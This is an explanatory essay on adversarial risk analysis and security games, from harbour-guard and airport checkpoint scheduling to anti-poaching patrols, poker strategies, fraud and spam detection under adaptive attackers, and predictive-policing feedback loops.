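Adversarial risk analysis grew out of a 1982 proposal by Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey, which Howard Raiffa also supported. They thought a player should assign probabilities to an opponent's choices, as with any other uncertain event, and choose the action with the highest expected value. The game theorist John Harsanyi objected the same year.

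Wang quotes a later objection by another game theorist, Roger Myerson. The smuggler's decision depends on an estimate of what the guard will do. To predict that decision, the guard therefore has to know what an intelligent smuggler would expect of the guard, which is the question the guard started with. Myerson concluded that the guard has to solve both decisions together, as game theory does.

Bayesian decision analysts reply that game theory assumes too much. Its standard solutions often require *common knowledge*, meaning both sides know the rules and payoffs, know that the other knows them, and so on indefinitely. But a convoy commander rarely knows what an insurgent leader values. Wang adds that preparing for a perfectly rational opponent, like planning for the worst case, can mean missing gains a real opponent would allow.

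The experiments support the analysts when the opponent is new to the situation. If most people stop after one or two steps, the guard can stop soon after them, and the circular reasoning Myerson described seldom arises. The experiments support the game theorists more when the opponent has had practice, as with the footballers whom Palacios-Huerta and Volij studied. Wang partly accepts Myerson's point in the solution for convoys, a procedure called *mirroring*. The commander copies the attacker's analysis, including the attacker's analysis of the commander, until the two are consistent. The result is close to an equilibrium, except that each side uses its own uncertain estimates of what the other wants.

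A defender can also combine the approaches. A guard who always watches the slow road catches 60% of the smugglers if the estimate of their levels is right, and none if they all take the fast road. A guard who chooses a road by tossing a coin catches half in either case. A guard who watches the slow road 70% of the time catches 54% if the estimate is right and at least 30% if it is wrong. Designers of poker programs face the same choice, and *Poker Arena* (2026) cites work by Ganzfried and Sandholm on how much a player can win from an unknown opponent's mistakes while limiting the possible loss.

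All of this assumes that smugglers have to guess where the guard is. If they can watch the roads for a month first, how far ahead they think matters much less, and the guard needs randomised patrols that work even when smugglers know how likely each road is to be patrolled.

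## Choosing a defence the opponent can observe

Until 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport ran one vehicle checkpoint a day. They kept it on one road all day and rotated the roads in a fixed order. An attacker who recorded its location for long enough could have worked out which roads would have no checkpoint on a given date. Choosing the road at random prevents this, but the defender has to calculate the probability of choosing each one.

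### One guard and two targets

Suppose a harbour has a fuel terminal, where a successful attack would cost £10 million, and a warehouse, where it would cost £4 million. A single guard can protect only one of them each night and stops any attack there. An attacker watches for weeks, learns how often the guard is at each place, and strikes where the expected damage is greatest.

| Guard's schedule | Expected loss at the terminal | Expected loss at the warehouse | Loss when the attacker picks the better target |
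|---|---|---|---|
| Always at the terminal | £0 | £4 million | £4 million |
| Toss a coin each night | £5 million | £2 million | £5 million |
| Terminal 71%, warehouse 29% | £2.9 million | £2.9 million | £2.9 million |

Tossing a coin is worse than never moving, because it leaves the terminal unguarded half the time. The guard does best by making the two targets equally attractive, as with the pursuer at the three bridges. If the guard is at the terminal with probability *p*, the expected loss is 10(1 − *p*) there and 4*p* at the warehouse. These are equal when *p* is 10/14, or about 71%.

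The guard has to choose at random each night, with a 71% chance of guarding the terminal. Spending weekdays at the terminal and weekends at the warehouse also covers the terminal on 71% of nights, but an opponent who learns the schedule will attack on a Saturday, and the guard will lose £10 million.

This is a *leader-follower* or *Stackelberg* game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other observes it before choosing. The harbour gains nothing by going first, because the game is zero-sum and its best schedule would be the same if both sides chose at once. Going first helps when the attacker also has something to lose. Suppose the attacker gains from a successful attack what the harbour loses, counts capture as a loss of £8 million, and can stay at home. If the guard is at the terminal 60% of the time, an attack there is worth 40% of £10 million minus 60% of £8 million, or −£0.8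 million, to the attacker. An attack on the warehouse is also worth −£0.8 million, so the attacker stays at home and the harbour loses nothing. Under the 71% schedule, attacking the warehouse would still have been worth £0.6 million.

This works only if the attacker knows the odds, so the harbour gains from letting people watch its guard. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) gives an abstract example in which a leader earns 2 if both sides choose at once and 3.5 by committing publicly to equal odds.

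### Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

The airport police began using such a game in August 2007 to place checkpoints, and in November to send dog teams to the eight terminals. They tell their program, ARMOR, how many checkpoints they can staff and when. It then estimates what the police and the attacker would each gain or lose for every combination of roads. The estimates depend on what each road leads to and how busy it is, since officers are less likely to spot a car in heavy traffic. ARMOR calculates the best probabilities for the police to use and draws a schedule from them. With three possible sites and two checkpoints, it might choose the two most important sites 70% of the time and each of the other pairs 15%.

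The police do not know who will attack, so ARMOR allows for several types of attacker, such as a 20% chance of a well-financed terrorist and an 80% chance of an amateur. Earlier methods merged all the types into one attacker with a plan for each type, which gives 4,096 combined plans for four types and eight terminals. ARMOR's method handles each type separately. It solved the dog-team problem with four types in under 80 seconds, while an older method could not solve it with three types in 20 minutes.

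*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) collects the evidence on whether ARMOR works. Three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule scored better than six teams assigned to terminals with equal odds. But ARMOR's designers scored both schedules using ARMOR's own payoffs and assumed an ideal attacker, so ARMOR could not have scored worse with equal numbers of teams. In a laboratory game about pirates guarding treasure, people paid by results chose where to attack. ARMOR's odds did better than equal odds whether the players could see the defender's strategy fully, partly or not at all. The game is better evidence because real people chose the targets, although they were not terrorists.

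In January 2009, officers at ARMOR's checkpoints found guns in seven stops, including 22 in one car, and made five arrests. Taylor and colleagues call this encouraging but not conclusive. They had no figures from before ARMOR for comparison. The police had meanwhile received a larger budget and were running several checkpoints a day instead of one, which would turn up more guns on any schedule.

Nobody measured how much ARMOR delayed travellers or how well it deterred attacks, which would require knowing how many attacks would have happened without it. Switching it off on some days to compare would have been impractical and possibly unethical.

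Airport Technology's *Game theory at Los Angeles Airport* describes GUARDS, a more sophisticated successor to ARMOR that the US Transportation Security Administration was evaluating for hundreds of airports. Researchers still cite the Los Angeles checkpoints as a practical application of security games, as in *Memory Assignment for Finite-Memory Strategies in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (2025), but this does not show the police still use ARMOR.

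### Patrols against poachers

Park rangers have more data on their opponents than airport police do, because poachers strike often and leave snares behind. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes the three parts of the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS), which dates from 2014: a model that predicts where poachers will strike, a game that turns the predictions into patrol probabilities, and a planner that fits routes to the terrain. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2020), the first version ignored terrain, and its designers had to limit it to routes that rangers could walk. PAWS does not assume that poachers are perfectly rational. It first used a quantal response model and now learns their habits from patrol records.

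Those records are hard to learn from because rangers can easily miss a hidden snare. PAWS therefore trains several models, each without the "nothing found" reports from places where rangers patrolled less than a certain distance.

Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, tested PAWS's predictions in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They chose areas that rangers had seldom patrolled and did not tell the rangers the risk PAWS had predicted for each one. The table combines two trials in each park and counts one-kilometre squares.

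| Predicted risk | Uganda: squares with signs of poaching | Cambodia: squares with signs of poaching |
|---|---|---|
| High | 23 of 54 (43%) | 21 of 64 (33%) |
| Medium | 12 of 55 (22%) | 7 of 65 (11%) |
| Low | 3 of 23 (13%) | None |

The Ugandan result is weaker than it looks because rangers covered about 5 kilometres per high-risk square and 2.5 per low-risk square, which gave them more chance of finding signs where PAWS expected them. Per kilometre, they found signs slightly more often in the medium-risk squares than in the high-risk ones. In Cambodia, rangers searched all three risk groups about equally hard, so the difference there is much better evidence that PAWS can distinguish risky areas from safe ones.

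The Cambodian rangers also removed more than 1,000 snares in the first month, compared with the two or three hundred they said they usually removed. But the number of rangers had more than doubled since 2016, and snares may have built up in areas that few patrols had visited.

None of these trials tested whether poaching fell, or whether poachers found random patrols harder to avoid than the rangers' usual ones. A trial in Malaysia did use the game, and rangers found many signs of people and animals. That shows the patrols went to the right places, but not that poachers failed to predict them. Xu and colleagues also calculate from the model that rangers would find 30% more snares on average if they avoided areas where the predictions were uncertain. But areas that nobody patrols stay uncertain, a feedback loop that also occurs in predictive policing.

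In 2019 the team planned to reach more than 800 parks through SMART, the software in which rangers record their patrols. SMART 7 later included a test version of PAWS. According to SMART, a visit to a reserve in Belize raised new difficulties because poachers there use guns rather than snares. In October 2025 SMART formed an alliance with EarthRanger, another widely used conservation program (Wildlife Conservation Society, *The SMART Partnership and EarthRanger Announce New Global Alliance to Transform Conservation*, 2025).

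*Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) uses the kind of model behind AI image generators to produce many plausible responses by poachers, then looks for a randomised patrol plan that works against all of them. Its forecasts on real poaching data were better than those of existing methods.

### Random inspections

Ticket inspectors, tax auditors and traffic police face many small offenders. A passenger who cares only about money will buy a £3 ticket if the fine is £60 and the chance of meeting an inspector is above 5%. If fare dodgers learn to spot inspectors and get off in time to avoid 60% of the fines, that chance must be above 12.5% to deter them.

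The best evidence on how offenders learn comes from randomised trials on roads and in markets. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019) studied a campaign against drunk driving that covered 183 police stations in Rajasthan, India. Some stations kept their checkpoint at the best site, while others rotated it among three. Rotating checkpoints cut night-time accidents by 17% and night-time deaths by 25%, whereas fixed ones had no significant effect because drivers learned to avoid them. In the trial's registry entry, Banerjee et al. (2017) estimate that police should hold half their checks on roads with less drunk driving, for the same reason that the harbour's guard should sometimes visit the warehouse.

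Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, worked with Chilean inspectors enforcing a ban on selling hake, an endangered fish, each September. The inspectors visited some markets on a predictable schedule and others unpredictably, and some more often than others. Researchers posing as shoppers tried to buy hake every day. Predictable visits became less effective over time, as sellers moved their sales to other days.

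Frequent visits also worked less well than infrequent ones. The sellers learned more about how inspections worked from each visit and started hiding the fish. This conflicts with the simple calculation for the ticket inspector, in which more checks always help. An information campaign aimed at shoppers was almost as cost-effective as the inspections, and the Chilean government later expanded it.

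Banks could test random checks more easily than airports can. Taylor and colleagues point out that fraud is far more frequent than terrorism, and that companies can often tell afterwards which cases were fraudulent and can run several methods side by side.

### Exploiting a habit or staying safe

The 71% schedule loses £2.9 million per attack, however the attacker chooses a target. Suppose the harbour's records show that attackers choose the terminal 90% of the time. Keeping the guard there all the time would lose only 10% of £4 million, or £0.4 million per attack. Once attackers noticed, they would all go to the warehouse and the loss would rise to £4 million. A compromise, such as 85% at the terminal, loses £1.7 million while attackers keep to their old pattern and at most £3.4 million afterwards.

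Playing safe also has a drawback in games. Borghetti notes that a player who picks rock, paper and scissors with equal probability will average zero against every opponent. Such a player can't expect to win a tournament in which others exploit the weak entrants.

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007), a paper on poker, formalises this choice for a player whose model of the opponent may be wrong. The *restricted Nash response* is the player's equilibrium strategy in a modified game, where the opponent must follow the model with probability *p* and can otherwise play whatever hurts the player most. If *p* is 0, the result is ordinary equilibrium play, and if *p* is 1, it is the best response to the model. The paper proves that no other strategy with the same worst case does better against the model.

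At the harbour, *p* is the guard's confidence that the attacker will keep to the 90% habit. Moving from the 71% schedule to a permanent post at the terminal saves about £2.5 million if the habit holds and costs £1.1 million if the attacker responds in the most damaging way. The guard should stay at the terminal if *p* is above about 32%, and otherwise keep to the 71% schedule. Poker offers more room for compromise. Johanson and colleagues found that a player could give up a small part of the winnings and become much harder to exploit.

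They tested this on computer programs playing two-player Texas Hold'em. The table shows winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who always folds loses 750.

| Program the strategy targets | Best response, against its target | Best response, average against eight programs | Restricted response, against its target | Restricted response, average against eight programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
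| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |

The best responses won heavily against their targets and lost to almost everybody else. The restricted responses kept a good part of the winnings without the heavy losses. But a program that played close to equilibrium averaged 56, more than two of the three restricted responses in the table, so a player who does not know the opponent may gain nothing from the method. The method did better when a program held four restricted responses and learned during play which to use. That program won more than the near-equilibrium player, even against two opponents it had no model of.

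*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes a program that sets a limit on its average loss per hand to a perfect opponent. It starts from equilibrium play and departs from it only when the statistics confirm that the opponent has a habit. Before using a new strategy, it calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against it, and rejects the strategy if that amount exceeds the limit. A wrong model of the opponent can therefore reduce the program's winnings but cannot push its expected loss over the limit. Its expected loss stayed within the limit over 36,000 hands of three small games.

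Some of the test opponents feinted by faking a habit and then punishing the program for exploiting it. The program lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand to them with the limit and 1.25 without it.

This safety makes the program slow to act. It needs about 1,000 observations to confirm that an opponent does something 28% of the time instead of 10%. Against 12 opponents with faint habits, it exploited one within 800 hands and seven within 5,000. It also works only in games small enough to calculate the worst case exactly, and full Texas Hold'em is far too large. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) deals with larger games, and cites a simpler rule from Ganzfried and Sandholm, which is to risk only what you have already gained from the opponent's mistakes. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a program to exploit weak players directly. In a small version of poker, it won the most against reckless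 opponents and nearly broke even against an equilibrium player.

A large bank may see 1,000 frauds of one kind in a month, so it can exploit thieves' habits and watch for a change. An airport's police may never see an attack, so they have no habits to exploit and good reason to stay with the safe schedule.

### How calculated schedules fail

A schedule can fail if the payoffs behind it are wrong. If the harbour's attacker in fact doesn't mind capture at all, the 60% schedule meant to deter every attack loses £4 million at the terminal. ARMOR's payoffs came from interviews with security experts. Its designers tested the schedule by multiplying the police's loss from every successful attack by four, and it hardly changed. This was a mild test, because it left the relative sizes of the losses the same. The same multiplication would not change the harbour's 71% either. Taylor and colleagues accept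 that other changes to the payoffs could alter a schedule completely.

The 71% schedule loses the same amount wherever the attack comes, so it does no worse if the attacker does not watch. The schedule that relies on deterrence is more fragile, because an attacker who watches for only three nights has a 22% chance of seeing the guard at the terminal every time, and may conclude that nobody ever guards the warehouse. Publicity can help. Local television, newspapers and *Newsweek* covered ARMOR, and security experts thought that its visibility added to deterrence.

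Staff may not follow the schedule. If the harbour's guard dislikes the warehouse and skips half the nights there, the terminal gets 86% of the nights and the expected loss at the warehouse rises to £3.4 million. ARMOR lets officers override its choices, for example when they have a tip about a particular road, and warns them when an override would distort the odds. Frequent overrides would make the schedule less random, since people are bad at choosing randomly. By 2010 the officers had not changed the schedules, which Taylor and colleagues take as a sign of confidence. They objected to the first dog-team schedules, which dictated their movements in too much detail, and preferred a looser version.

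Rajasthan's police found it harder to comply. Banerjee, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) report in *Improving Police Performance in Rajasthan, India* that reforms that took power from middle managers were poorly carried out and had no effect. Officers ran the checkpoints much better when good work could earn them a transfer from the reserve barracks to a desirable police station. In the later trial, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Drunk Drivers*, teams from those barracks more reliably arrived at the checkpoints and stayed for the full time.

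Attacks can also move elsewhere. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite a study in which intensive policing pushed crime into nearby areas and did not reduce violent crime overall. They also describe firms in Ecuador that responded to better checks on their revenue by reporting higher costs, so their tax bills stayed the same. Taylor and colleagues argue that ARMOR still succeeds in defending the airport if it sends attackers elsewhere.

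That standard is reasonable for an airport but poor for a city. Suppose a ferry pier next to the harbour has no guard, and an attack there would cost £6 million. The 71% schedule makes the pier the attacker's best target, so the harbour suffers no attacks and the city loses £6 million. If the same guard also covered the pier, the best schedule would protect the terminal about 61% of the time, the pier 36% and the warehouse 3%, and the expected loss would be £3.9 million.

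## Keeping up with an opponent who adapts

The harbour's guard can let attackers learn the odds, because the schedule still picks a place at random each night. But most fraud detectors and spam filters treat identical cases the same way, so an opponent who finds something that gets through can keep sending it.

Suppose a bank blocks any payment over £500 from a phone it has not seen before. A gang's £800 payments start to fail, so it tries smaller sums and finds that £450 goes through. Its victims report their losses over the next few weeks, the bank lowers the limit to £300, and the gang tries smaller sums again. Each round consists of detection, probing, adaptation and retraining. Whether the bank reduces fraud over time depends on how long each step takes and what it costs each side.

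### A spam filter and a spammer

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this cycle as a game between a spam filter and a spammer. The filter scores each email by its words, raising the score for words that are more common in spam and lowering it for words that are more common in honest mail. The spammer can disguise an email by changing words, but each change has a cost, and the spammer gives up if the cheapest disguise that works costs more than the email is worth. In the simplest version, getting an email through is worth 20 to the spammer and adding a word costs 1, so the spammer can add up to 20 harmless words.

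Dalvi and colleagues then changed the filter to account for the spammer's disguises. When an email looks innocent, the new filter works out which spam messages the spammer would have disguised as this email, and includes their probability when estimating how likely the email is to be spam. The researchers tested both filters on 2,893 messages from a linguistics mailing list, of which 481 were spam.

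| What the spammer does | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the new filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | Not tested |
| Adds harmless words | 481 | 93 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The new filter also blocked at most one honest email, compared with two for the ordinary filter. A spammer would have disguised an obviously suspicious email, so an undisguised one is more likely to be honest.

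The test favoured the new filter because it gave that filter the spammer's exact costs and method. It also gave the spammer complete knowledge of the ordinary filter, an assumption Lowd and Meek call unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. They found efficient ways for an attacker to learn enough to evade filters that simply add up evidence. A defender who keeps the filter's details secret should therefore still expect attackers to evade it eventually by probing.

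When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for many rounds, the filter's results alternated between two levels, although it always did better than an ordinary filter. Once spammers had added certain harmless words to their emails, the filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam. The spammers then dropped them, the words began to look harmless again, and the spammers went back to using them.

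### Ordinary change and the opponent's reaction

*Concept drift* is change over time in the pattern that a detection model learned to recognise. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, by Tax, de Vries and colleagues at the travel company Booking.com (2021), distinguishes *natural drift* from *adversarial drift*. Natural drift happens when honest customers change their behaviour, for example by starting to pay from Spain in August. Adversarial drift happens when fraudsters react to the defence, as the gang does when it cuts its payments to £450. A company can also cause drift itself. If it adds a check when people open accounts, a different mix of accounts reaches the model at the payment stage.

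Retraining on recent data works well for natural drift, because customers do not change their spending in response to the bank's model. It works less well against an opponent. Dalvi and colleagues point out that ordinary methods for handling drift let the pattern change over time but do not allow for changes that the detector itself causes. A bank that retrains on last month's £450 thefts learns a pattern that the gang will drop as soon as the bank starts blocking those thefts.

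A bank can test which kind of drift it faces. It could lower the limit to £300 for a random half of new phones and keep it at £500 for the rest. If payments start to bunch just under £300 in one half and just under £500 in the other, somebody is reacting to the limits.

### Amazon's threshold

*FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to decide which orders to pass and which to send to an investigator. For an order with price *v*, the system compares the results of both choices, using the profit margin (*m*), the share of the price lost to a fraud (*d*), the cost of an investigation (*c*) and the cost of annoying an honest customer (*f*).

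| | Honest order | Fraudulent order |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Gain *v* × *m* | Lose *v* × *d* |
| Investigate | Lose *c* + *f* | Lose *c* |

If *s* is the probability of fraud, passing the order is worth (1 − *s*)*vm* − *svd* on average. Investigating it costs *c* in either case, plus *f* if the customer is honest, so it is worth −*c* − (1 − *s*)*f*. Passing is the better choice when

*s* < (*vm* + *c* + *f*) ÷ (*v*(*m* + *d*) + *f*)

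One line of the paper's derivation counts *c* twice, but its final formula is correct. Suppose the margin is 0.1, the loss is 0.9, an investigation costs $5, and annoying a customer costs $20.

| Order | Calculation | Passes if the probability of fraud is below |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 25.5 ÷ 25 | Always passes |
| $50 | 30 ÷ 70 | 43% |
| $500 | 75 ÷ 520 | 14% |
| $5,000 | 525 ÷ 5,020 | 10% |

A simpler rule would investigate whenever the price times the probability of fraud is high. Butler and colleagues reject it because it would hold almost every expensive order for an investigator, including those from good customers. Their own table questionably assumes that an honest order earns nothing if it is investigated, as if the customer always gave up. If the sale went ahead after the check, the threshold for a $500 order would fall from 14% to about 5%.

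The calculation treats the probability of fraud as given, but thieves can change their orders until they pass. Butler and colleagues say that fraudsters "poke" around a system for holes, and that their orders tend to cluster just below the threshold. A thief who cannot get the fraud probability of a $500 order below 14% might get ten $50 orders approved at 40% each.

FraudFox therefore learns most from cases near the threshold. It combines the scores of several risk-assessing programs, giving each a weight, and adjusts the weights whenever it learns whether an order was fraudulent. The influence of each case is

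β × exp(−α × distance from the threshold)

where β and α are settings. If β is 2 and α is 0.5, a case on the threshold counts as 2, a case two units away as 0.74 and a case six units away as 0.10.

FraudFox can also reduce the influence of older cases. It estimates how uncertain each weight is, and the more uncertain the weights are, the further a new case moves them. Normally each new case reduces the uncertainty, so the weights gradually stop moving. FraudFox can multiply each adjustment by a number *a*. If *a* is 1, the adjustment stays the same. If *a* is above 2, each new case increases the uncertainty, so the next one counts for more.

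Butler and colleagues tested this on artificial data with two risk programs, one nearly perfect and one nearly useless, which swapped roles halfway through the test. Without adaptation, errors stayed high after the swap. FraudFox recovered, and did so faster when it forgot old cases. They also report a visible fall in fraud losses at Amazon, but give no figures. Neither test measures the drawback of forgetting, which is that an opponent can return to an old trick once the defender has forgotten it, as the spammers' recycled words show.

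### Verdicts that arrive late or never

A detector can learn only from cases whose true outcome becomes known, which depends partly on the defender's own decisions. This problem is called *selective labels*, where a "label" is the confirmed verdict on a case. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of bail. If a judge releases a defendant, the court finds out whether the defendant commits another offence before trial, but if the judge refuses bail, nobody finds out. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that the judge may have noticed something that isn't in the records. Released defendants may then differ from jailed ones who look the same on paper, in which case a program that learns from the released ones will misjudge the others.

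Payment companies have the same problem. Tax and colleagues explain that these companies learn about fraud from their investigators and from outside reports, such as a card company's notice that a customer has disputed a payment. Both can take a long time, and a blocked payment never produces a dispute. If a company blocks 1,000 payments and 900 of them were honest, it may still record all 1,000 as successes.

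*SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) describes how the cryptocurrency company Coinbase tried to deal with both delay and selection. A conventional program screens all payments, and the SR-Fraud system reviews the doubtful ones. A language model receives the payment, up to 15 of the customer's recent payments and a summary of how quickly they followed one another. It assigns a risk level from 1 to 5, and a level of 4 or 5 blocks the payment.

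The language model never changes. Once a week, a second AI agent studies past mistakes and suggests rules for borderline cases, which can block a case scored 3 or let through one scored 4. An ordinary program tests the suggestions on confirmed cases and adopts only those that pass. In the experiment, verdicts became available only after two weekly cycles, so the rules for week 8 could use only cases from week 6 or earlier.

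The system gets data on the frauds it missed, because customers dispute them, but not on the honest payments it blocked. To decide which level-4 payments to release, it uses the outcomes of similar level-3 payments, which it allowed, and assumes the level-4 payments would have turned out the same way. Tan and colleagues could check this assumption because Coinbase had allowed all the test payments. With the real verdicts on the level-4 payments, the system would have caught 2.7 percentage points more of the fraud. Adopted rules create the same problem, because they block the payments that would show whether they still work.

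The test used 16,140 payments over nine weeks, including 813 frauds. In the eighth week, one coordinated attack produced a burst of 206 frauds using small sums. The table compares SR-Fraud with CatBoost, a standard machine-learning program, when each blocked 982 payments. It shows how much more of the fraud each caught, in percentage points, than a CatBoost model that was never retrained.

| Detector | All 813 frauds | The burst of 206 |
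|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, retrained monthly | +4.6 | +10.2 |
| SR-Fraud | +8.2 | +34.5 |

In the burst, SR-Fraud caught about 50 more frauds than the retrained model. Over the whole test, its lead was small enough to be due to chance. The weekly rules cannot have learned from the burst, because the verdicts on its payments arrived after the test had ended. Nearly all the advantage came from the language model comparing each payment with the customer's recent ones. It blocked 61% of the payments in one group when given another customer's history, compared with 4.5% when given the right one.

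The program that tests the rules seems necessary. When the language model wrote itself free-text advice every week and nothing checked it, the share of payments blocked rose to between 15% and 41%, depending on the model. But the checked version ran 9,789 tests to adopt eight rules, without formally correcting for the chance that some would pass by luck. Upgrading the model can also make detection worse. Sonnet 4.6 caught 5 percentage points more of the fraud than the CatBoost model that was never retrained, and its successor, Sonnet 5, caught 17 points less.

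All these results come from one company's data, which outsiders cannot examine. The burst was a single attack, so catching much of it is closer to one success than to 206. The test kept every confirmed fraud but only some of the honest payments, which makes fraud look more common and alerts more accurate than they are. It also replayed old payments, so it could not show how quickly SR-Fraud would have adapted when a real gang changed its method in response.

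### Patrols that find what they look for

Police records contain the crimes that victims report and those that officers come across, which are more numerous where officers spend more time. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) examined what happens when software learns from such records. It used the published algorithm of the company PredPol, in which each crime raises the predicted risk nearby for a while, somewhat as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks.

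Lum and Isaac applied a predictive policing algorithm to drug crimes recorded by the police in Oakland, California. Two areas with largely non-white and poor populations had about 200 times more drug arrests than the rest of the city, although health surveys suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly. The algorithm would have targeted black residents for extra policing at about twice the rate of white residents. Lum and Isaac also ran a simulation in which they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. When these extra crimes were added to the next day's data, the algorithm predicted an increasingly high probability of crime in the same places.

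Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that such loops can arise even when the police are completely honest. In their model, an officer visits one of two areas each day, and the chance of choosing an area equals its share of all crimes recorded so far. If the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one area and 11% in the other, the officer eventually goes to the second area practically every day. If the chances are equal, the officer's time settles at a split that depends on luck and the old records.

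Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the data. Suppose an officer spends 90 days in area A and 10 in area B, and finds a crime on 10% of days in each. The records show nine crimes in A and one in B. If the police discard 90% of A's records and 10% of B's, they keep an average of 0.9 for each area, which correctly shows that the areas are equal. But they learn slowly, because on average fewer than two of the ten records remain. Ensign and colleagues also assume that officers find crime in proportion to how much there is. Where that is untrue, their correction may fail.

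Using only crimes that victims report avoids most of this loop, and a trial gives some support for doing so. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed an experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day, a random draw decided whether officers' map of 20 small areas to patrol came from an algorithm that used reported burglaries and car crimes or from a human analyst. The ethnic make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. The algorithm's areas had about twice as many arrests, but also about twice as much crime, and arrests per crime were no higher.

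The trial compared the algorithm with analysts, who may have had biases of their own, and did not follow a feedback loop over years. Crime is also reported unevenly. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá, in which the software predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims seldom went to the police, whatever the true crime rate. In the study's own 300-day simulation of Baltimore, predictive software was fairer and more accurate than the older practice of patrolling known hot spots, but its bias grew faster. Unlike in Oakland, it sometimes sent too many officers to white neighbourhoods.

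Offenders can also benefit from the loop. A burglar who notices that patrols keep returning to the same streets can target other streets, and if victims there rarely call the police, the software will keep rating those streets as safe.

### Networks, battlefields and games

A hospital may record every log-in to its servers but no activity on its scanners. If it catches an intruder on a server, the next one may hide on a scanner. Alerts then fall, which looks like success. Retraining the detection system on past alerts only makes it better at watching the servers. Recording more activity would help, but it would take more storage and give the security team more alerts to check.

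A payment company can wait for disputes to show which frauds it missed, but in war nobody is obliged to supply such information, and a side may not find out for a long time why its methods have stopped working. In July 1943 British bombers attacking Hamburg dropped clouds of foil strips, which swamped the German radars with false echoes. The Germans sent up fighters that found the bombers by eye, then fitted their night fighters with a longer-wavelength radar that the strips did not affect. The British got hold of this radar in July 1944, when a German crew landed in England by mistake, and soon began to drop longer strips.

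Designers of computer opponents have much better records. If players discover that a computer general always defends its left, the designer can see them all attacking on the right. But players who found the general too hard and gave up are missing from the data, so a program that learns only from the rest may become harder still. Players can also exploit a program that adapts too predictably, as most students did with the simplest prediction programs in Brockbank and Vul's rock, paper, scissors experiment.

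### Attackers who use AI

AI can speed up the attacker's half of the cycle. In a laboratory experiment, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (*FRAUD-RLA*, 2025) trained a program by trial and error to produce card payments that fraud detectors would accept. It worked against two kinds of detector on three datasets, without access to the detectors' inner workings or customers' past payments. The experiment shows that software can probe fraud detectors, but not that criminals use it this way.

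Lunghi and colleagues also explain that such an attacker is limited by the number of stolen cards, because each failed attempt may use one up. The thief has to divide the cards between looking for a method that works and using the best one found so far, and any method may stop working when the bank updates its model. AI makes it easier to think of new attempts but does not supply more cards, so it should help attackers most where attempts are nearly free, as with spam or scanning a network for weaknesses.

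Attackers take up new tools quickly, as they did with ARTEX, but that is different from changing methods quickly after a defender blocks them. If software let a gang change its method within days, a defender who waits two weeks for verdicts, as in the Coinbase test, would always learn about an attack after it had ended. That defender would have to rely more on spotting unusual behaviour without verdicts, as SR-Fraud's language model did during the burst.

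### Paying to learn

A defender can get around selective labels by letting a small random share of suspect cases through. Tax and colleagues suggest using such a control group to set thresholds. If the bank with 10,890 alerts from a million payments allows a random 1% of the flagged ones, it lets through about 109 payments, including nine frauds. At an average theft of £200, this costs £1,800. The bank gets an unbiased but rough estimate of the share of its alerts that are correct, probably between 3% and 13%. After ten million payments the range would narrow to about 7% to 10%, and the cost would rise to £18,000.

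A bank that lets some suspicious payments through to test its fraud detector should bear any losses itself, since otherwise a few unlucky customers would pay for its research. It could also exclude large payments from the test, but it would then learn nothing about them. Customs officers cannot let a suspected nuclear smuggler through as a test. They can search a few random vehicles that look harmless, which shows what their detector misses but not how many of its alerts are false.

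Random checks use up investigators' time. Insurers usually investigate the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud, but Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, show in simulations that a model trained only on these claims can stay wrong however many it is trained on. They suggest choosing claims at random, in proportion to their predicted probability of fraud. If an insurer can investigate one of four claims, with predicted probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, always choosing the most suspicious finds a fraud 50% of the time. Choosing at random in proportion to these probabilities finds one 36.5% of the time, so the insurer gives up about a quarter of its successes to learn.

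An insurer could spend less by investigating, on most days, the claim its model ranks as most suspicious and only occasionally checking others. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes this approach for card payments. Purely random checks waste effort on payments the model already classifies with high confidence, so investigators can focus most of their exploratory checks on the payments where its confidence is lowest. But a model may be highly confident and wrong about a new kind of fraud, and only an occasional random check would reveal that.

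### Rules that are expensive to get around

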